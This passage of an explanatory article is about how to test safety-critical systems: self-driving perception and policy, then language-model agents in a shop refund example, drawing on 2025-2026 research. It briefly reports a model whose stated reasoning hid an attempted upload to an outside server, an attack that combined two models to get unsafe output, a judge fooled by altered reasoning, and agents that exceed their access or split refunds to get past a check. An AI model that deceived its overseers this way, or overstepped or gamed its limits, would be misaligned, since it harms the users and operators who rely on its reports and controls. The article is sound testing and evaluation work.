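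Zheng and colleagues also recommend the *Simplex* architecture, in which a learned controller drives while a monitor checks that conditions are still safe. If they aren't, a much simpler controller takes over. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the simple controller work. But like the monitors that check contracts, this one can react only to what the system can observe.

### Mobileye's separate channels

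Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance and automated driving systems to carmakers, splits its safety argument between perception and driving policy, the software that decides what the car does. Three of its researchers, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, explain why in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted fewer than one fatal accident in a billion hours of driving. Showing this through test driving alone would take on the order of a billion hours, and developers would have to start again after each change to the software.

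For the policy, they replaced most of the driving with rules that software can check. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* is the car's own speed, *w* the speed of the car in front, *ρ* the response time, *a* the car's maximum acceleration during that time, *b* its minimum braking afterwards, and *B* the hardest braking expected of the car in front. With both cars at 20 metres per second, *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. A policy that follows all the rules should never cause a crash, provided that perception is right and others behave within the assumed limits. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the guarantee for the policy depends on an assumption that the perception system has to meet.

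Mobileye deals with perception by building two channels, one with cameras only and one with radar and laser sensors only, and testing each by itself. Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, both channels err in the same hour once in

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours.

About 30,000 hours without an error would support the claim for one channel at 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/*n* bound. Testing the pair directly would take about 300 million hours, and the whole saving comes from assuming that the two channels' errors are independent.

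Two channels also cannot reduce both misses and false alarms at once. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels fail to detect it, but an error in either one can cause a false alarm. The 2017 paper therefore uses a majority vote of three subsystems. Mobileye has since described an arrangement in which one subsystem proposes an answer, a second checks it, and a third provides a fallback if the check fails.

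### Are the channels' errors independent?

The case for independence is mainly physical. Darkness and low sun trouble a camera but not a radar, and a metal object by the roadside can confuse a radar but not a camera. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that heavy rain or snow affects both cameras and laser sensors, but argue that the errors differ, because the camera tends to miss objects while the laser sensor reports objects that aren't there. They also don't need perfect independence. Their argument works if

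P(both err) ≤ *c* × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

for some modest number *c*.

The best-known evidence against assuming independence comes from software without any learned parts. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than would be expected if they failed independently. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The experiment shows that separate development is not enough to prevent programs from failing together, but it doesn't show that Mobileye's channels do so, because a camera and a radar have less in common than two programs written from one specification.

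Difficult conditions can raise *c* even when neither channel influences the other. Suppose that conditions are bad in 1 per cent of hours, and that each channel then errs with probability 0.9 per cent, compared with 0.001 per cent at other times. Each still averages about one error in 10,000 hours. The probability that both err in the same hour is

0.01 × 0.009² + 0.99 × 0.00001² ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or once in about 1.2 million hours. That is 81 times as often as the simple product predicts. (Errors that persist from one image to the next cause the same trouble within a single channel.)

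Measuring *c* directly is hard, as testing the whole system is, because joint errors are so rare. If developers recorded both channels for 100,000 hours and saw no joint error, the joint rate could still be 3 in 100,000 hours, 3,000 times the claimed rate. They can learn more from small errors, which are common enough to count. If both channels tend to make small errors in the same scenes, they may also make dangerous errors in the same scenes.

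### Waymo's layers

Waymo puts more weight on testing the complete system. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo sort hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers hardware and software faults, the behavioural layer covers how the car drives, and the operational layer covers events in service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Component tests contribute mostly to the architectural layer. For the behavioural layer, Waymo relies on closed-loop simulation, staged tests on closed tracks and driving on public roads. By 2020 it had reported more than 15 billion miles of simulated driving, compared with about 20 million on public roads.

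One of Waymo's methods is to run its software in reconstructions of real crashes and compare it with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in a set of reconstructed fatal crashes, its software avoided 75 per cent of the collisions and the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent. Because the test runs the whole system, Waymo does not have to argue separately how detection errors affect braking, but the result depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the sensors and the other driver.

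Waymo can also check its predictions against data from a large fleet. A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than a human benchmark. The software changed during those miles, so the figure covers more than one version. A supplier without a fleet has no comparable data before a carmaker adopts its product. Mobileye sells to carmakers and Waymo runs its own cars, which probably explains part of the difference between their approaches.

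### Where should the effort go?

Some test engineers think that developers spend too much of their effort on component tests, at the bottom of the V. Cody, in *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems*, argues that testing should focus less on what a component outputs and more on what the system achieves. Testers who rely on held-out data assume that a model which meets its own requirements will do its job in the system, and Cody finds it unclear how accuracy figures could give that assurance. Cody proposes a *test harness* that evaluates information about the model together with the state of its subsystem, the whole system and the surroundings. Cody would keep component tests but make them part of larger tests.

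The simulator studies give this view its strongest support. In the experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues, most safety violations happened in scenarios where the steering network had passed its component test. More images of the same kind would have made the component test more precise but no better at predicting these violations. Early system tests would also reveal a badly chosen threshold, such as 0.90 for the stop sign detector, before developers spend months training models to reach it.

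Other engineers reply that system tests will never be numerous enough to reach the failures that matter most. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the standard calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car does no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

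without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years, and the software would have changed many times before they finished.

Component testers can target rare cases directly. A fleet may drive for months without encountering someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, but a team can stage and record 3,000 different crossings of this kind and run every new detector on the recordings overnight. If the detector finds the person in time in all of them, its failure rate on such crossings is probably below 0.1 per cent. No practical amount of ordinary driving would include enough of these crossings to support that claim.

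Simulation makes it practical to run system tests over billions of miles, but a simulator produces only the rare events that somebody has programmed, recorded or taught it to generate, and its images may be easier or harder to interpret than real ones. For these reasons, the UN regulation requires manufacturers to defend the credibility of their simulators, and an amendment to the parallel global rules, proposed in June 2026, would require them to document each simulator's limitations.

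Based on these numbers, component tests are the better choice for rare conditions that someone has already identified, but only if the system requirement determines what counts as a pass. For the emergency brake, developers would test the detector in conditions where a miss can violate that requirement, then run its failures in the closed loop. They would also keep some system tests for situations that nobody chose in advance. In the Tempe crash, the fault lay in how one component responded when another changed its classification, and no list of difficult images would have included it.

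## Does component testing work for language-model agents?

Component testing works well for some parts of an agent, such as the tools it calls, but it supports few conclusions about how the agent will use those tools. A car's engineers decide in advance which part receives the obstacle detector's output, whereas an agent's language model chooses where to send a tool's output during each run and may choose differently the next time.

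An *agent* here is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, and uses the result to choose the next one, so every run is a closed loop.

### Parts that testers can isolate

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. Testers can examine each of its parts alone.

| Part | Role | A possible component test |
|---|---|---|
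| Language model | Chooses the next action | Given a fixed prompt with an order and the returns policy, it chooses a refund |
| Instructions | Set out the task and its limits | Two wordings of the same rule lead to the same choices |
| Retrieval | Finds relevant documents | The current returns policy is among the first three results |
| Memory | Keeps notes between requests | After a customer moves, it returns the new address |
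| Tools | Carry out actions | The payment tool rejects a refund larger than the price |
| Control loop | Calls the model, runs the tools and ends the run | It stops after 20 actions |
| Other agents | Do part of the work | A fraud-checking agent classifies 500 labelled orders correctly |

The payment tool and the control loop are code with exact requirements, so testers can test them like any other software. The retrieval step and the fraud-checking agent are more like the obstacle detector, for which passing a test only shows that the error rate is below some limit.

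Testing the model on a fixed prompt is open-loop: the tester writes the whole prompt, whereas in use the prompt also contains the results of the model's earlier actions. Testers can get closer to real use by recording a run and replaying the tools' responses to a new version of the model. But if the new version looks up a different order than the old version did, the recording has no response to that search.

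A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in a run. A trajectory test checks this sequence as well as the final result. If the agent refunds the right amount but opens three other customers' orders along the way, it passes a test of the result but fails a trajectory test.

### One model in different software

In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term *harness* for everything around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and control loop. They argue that tests of a model help evaluate an agent but cannot establish how every agent that uses the model will behave.

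For example, suppose the refund agent's payment tool returns a long message that ends with "refund failed, card expired". If the harness passes on the whole message, the model asks the customer for another card. If the harness keeps only the first line to save space, the model may tell the customer that the money is on its way. A test that gives the model the full message will pass with either harness.

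Xiao and colleagues propose that future research test for this by keeping the model fixed and varying how the harness stores or summarises a failed tool result, but they report no experiments. According to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, two studies from 2026 found that the choice of framework, the software that connects the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

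Tests that examine only a model's text can also miss what it does with its tools. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Cohere about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next working on a defensive cybersecurity task. The model's written reasoning described answering without any tools, but it tried to upload something to an outside server.

### Ten steps at 99 per cent

Suppose a refund takes ten steps, and each step succeeds in 99 per cent of its component tests. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the agent completes

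0.99¹⁰ = 90.4 per cent

of its tasks. With 100 steps, it would complete only 37 per cent. The true figure for ten steps could be higher or lower, depending on how the errors are related and whether the agent can recover from them.

| Assumption | Calculation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent, and the agent never recovers | 0.99¹⁰ | 90.4% |
| A check catches half the errors, and the agent repeats the failed step once | (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99)¹⁰ | 95.1% |
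| All ten steps fail together, in one task in 100 | 0.99 | 99% |
| No two errors ever fall in the same task | 1 − 10 × 0.01 | 90% |
| Each step succeeds only 95% of the time on the agent's own intermediate results | 0.95¹⁰ | 59.9% |

Agents can often recover from mistakes because many mistakes are detectable. If an agent searches for an order number that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can try again. A mistaken refund is harder to reverse.

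If a single error is enough to ruin a task, more tasks succeed when the errors are concentrated in fewer of them, as with a detector's misses. But when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes, errors that both parts make are harmful. If the same model carries out the steps and checks them, it may accept its own misreading of the returns policy every time. The check then catches nothing, and the completion rate drops from 95.1 per cent back to 90.4.

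The last row is the most worrying because testers usually give each step a clean, correct input, but in a real run each step gets whatever the earlier steps produced. Robot skills that worked alone often failed in chains for the same reason.

### What component tests still cover

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped the research on validating agents and closely related autonomous systems. From 4,767 records, they selected 262 papers dated January 2019 to March 2026. They conclude that agents create a *decomposition mismatch*. Traditional testing assumes that tests of the components and a limited set of interactions can support a claim about the system. But agent failures often come from how the model combines its planning, memory and tools with the actions of users and other agents.

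Mirto and colleagues still consider component tests essential and assign them a narrower role:

- testing parts whose outputs depend on their inputs in a stable way
- testing the contracts at the boundaries between software services
- deliberately corrupting a tool's response or a message between agents, to see how the rest of the system copes
- controlling changes to the model and to the format of tool calls.

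None of these, they write, shows how to combine results about components into a claim about trajectories.

Some difficulties in testing agents are familiar from other software, such as changing surroundings and programs that behave differently from run to run. Mirto and colleagues identify three that are new or worse in agents. Nobody can list all the acceptable sequences of actions. Messages in ordinary language act as contracts, although they have no formal specification and their meaning can change without warning. An agent with a memory can change its behaviour even when its developers have changed nothing.

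They also sorted the papers by main concern.

| Main concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour: whether the agent acts competently and consistently | 105 |
| Safety: whether it stays within acceptable limits | 61 |
| Interaction between several agents | 47 |
| Regulation: whether outsiders can review the evidence | 35 |
| Validity over time: whether old test results still apply | 14 |

The last row matters because a refund agent that passed every test in March may be wrong in June if the shop has since changed its returns policy and the agent's memory is full of notes about the old one. Of the 53 papers published before 2025, 7 were on this concern, compared with only 7 of the 209 published since.

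These figures are counts of papers and don't measure the quality of their evidence. A single reviewer chose which papers to include, and Mirto and colleagues warn that having many papers on a subject doesn't mean its methods are mature. For example, of the 47 papers on interaction between agents, 36 built a benchmark, but none contributed an assurance case.

### Connections that form during the run

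Richard and colleagues explain in more detail why component test results don't support claims about the whole system. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and concluded that all of them hold less well for agents.

One of the eight is *composability*, which means that a component behaves in the assembled system much as it did in its tests, and that engineers can work out the system's behaviour from the components and their specified interactions. Both depend on an interface specified in advance, but between two agents the interface is a message that one agent writes during the run and the other has to interpret.

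Engineers can check two written contracts against each other, but this check can't cover messages that nobody has listed. If the fraud-checking agent checks only the payment card and then writes "this order looks fine", the refund agent may take that as approval of the refund.

Richard and colleagues describe four ways in which this complicates testing:

- The assembled system does something that nobody can trace to one component.
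- Several outputs are valid separately but contradict each other.
- An error gains credibility each time another agent passes it on.
- The arrangement of the agents affects the results as much as the agents themselves do.

Their example of contradictory outputs is a military planning system in which three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume that the same units are in different places at the same time. No test of a single planner can reveal this conflict.

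Testing the assembled system avoids the problem of composition but creates a statistical one, because the same task can turn out differently each time. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Testers need about 900 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 85 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

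In their review, Richard and colleagues inferred most of these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, and ran no tests. They also saw only public documents, so military testers in classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

### How groups of agents fail

Records of actual runs provide more direct evidence. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) analysed 150 runs with expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks.

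| Group | What it might look like in the refund system |
|---|---|
| System design | The instructions never state when the task is finished, so the agent keeps repeating a search |
| Misalignment between agents | The fraud-checking agent reports a problem, and the refund agent ignores it |
| Checking the result | No agent confirms that the payment went through |

Testers could find the first and third problems by reading the instructions and the system's plan. The second may appear only when both agents run together, because each agent can pass its own tests.

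*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two real cases in which agents had to agree on a probability. In one, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Two cases are too few to show how common these failures are, but in both the fault was in how the agents used each other's work.

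Some failures between agents are much simpler, and component tests can catch them. *MASLab* (2025) examined the errors of AgentVerse, a system that begins by asking a model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, output in the wrong format caused between about 20 and 57 per cent of the errors, depending on the questions. Developers can test for this by running that request many times and checking the format automatically. Newer and larger models probably make fewer such mistakes.

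Counting errors in failed runs can mislead unless the same errors are also counted in successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy, is based only on runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignore each other's messages just as often in successful runs, stopping them from doing so may not reduce failures.

### Which agent caused the failure?

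Developers need to know which component failed before they can repair it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify that component from the log of a failed run. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts identified the responsible agent and step for each failure.

Their definition is precise. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An action is a *decisive error* if

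*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that action corrected) = 0,

where the later actions change to fit the correction. If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

The last rule is a convention. Suppose one agent retrieves last year's returns policy and another applies it without noticing the date. Correcting either action would make the run succeed, but the rule assigns the failure to the first agent. A developer might still find it easier to add a date check to the second agent.

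The researchers tried three methods with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the error. The figures below are averages over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without access to the right answer to the task.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
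| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, but it did worse than guessing at finding the step. Even the best method for finding the step barely beat guessing, and accuracy fell further on long logs. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not do consistently better.

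These percentages describe an earlier generation of models. Research on the problem continues, and in September 2026 *DCFA* proposed a method based on causal reasoning. Part of the difficulty doesn't depend on the model, since the three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first judgements.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, even though the explanation of any single failure might be wrong.

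### Agents that are safe separately

A group of agents can violate a requirement that each agent meets on its own. Suppose a company has one agent that answers questions about the staff calendar and may reveal which days someone is away but not why. Another agent manages taxi bookings and may reveal dates and destinations but not passengers. Each agent passes a privacy test of its own answers.

A third agent that can question both could match four taxi trips to a cancer clinic with one employee's four absences. If the company has 200 employees and each is away on 5 per cent of days, the expected number whose unrelated absences would match all four dates is

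200 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.001.

The match therefore almost certainly identifies the patient. To find this problem, testers have to pool the agents' answers and check what someone could infer from the combination.

Measurements of this effect are scarce. In the clearest example Richard and colleagues cite, a 2024 experiment, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent from either model alone. They also quote a 2025 report on the risks of multi-agent systems: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". That report recommends reassessing the whole system whenever someone adds or rearranges agents, even if a new agent has passed its own tests.

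### Narrower claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims about how an agent system will behave. They think four narrower kinds of claim are achievable if the methods behind them mature.

| Claim | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The agent is suitable for a stated job under stated conditions | It handles requests in English for orders under £100 |
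| Evaluators can recognise a bad trajectory even when the result looks right | They detect that it opened other customers' orders |
| Software checks important actions before they take effect | The payment tool blocks refunds above £100 unless a person approves them |
| Testers have measured how much repeated runs vary | The same request led to the same decision in 97 of 100 runs |

The second claim often depends on a language model that judges the trajectories, and this judge needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Evaluators should therefore check the recorded actions directly where possible.

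Component testing supports the third claim best. The check on the payment tool is ordinary code with a complete specification. If the check works, and the agent has no other way to send money, no single refund above £100 can go out without approval, whatever the model does. This argument doesn't depend on the model's error rate, so it remains valid when developers switch to a new model.

The rule still has to express what the shop wants. An agent could issue four £90 refunds for one order, and each would pass the check. The shop can prevent this by limiting the total refunded per order, but the check must then keep a record of earlier refunds. If two agents can issue refunds and each keeps its own record, they could together pay out twice the limit, so they need to share one record.

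Such a check also cannot ensure that the agent does its job well. An agent that refuses every request never exceeds the limit, so the shop still needs to test complete runs to find out whether customers get the refunds they are owed.
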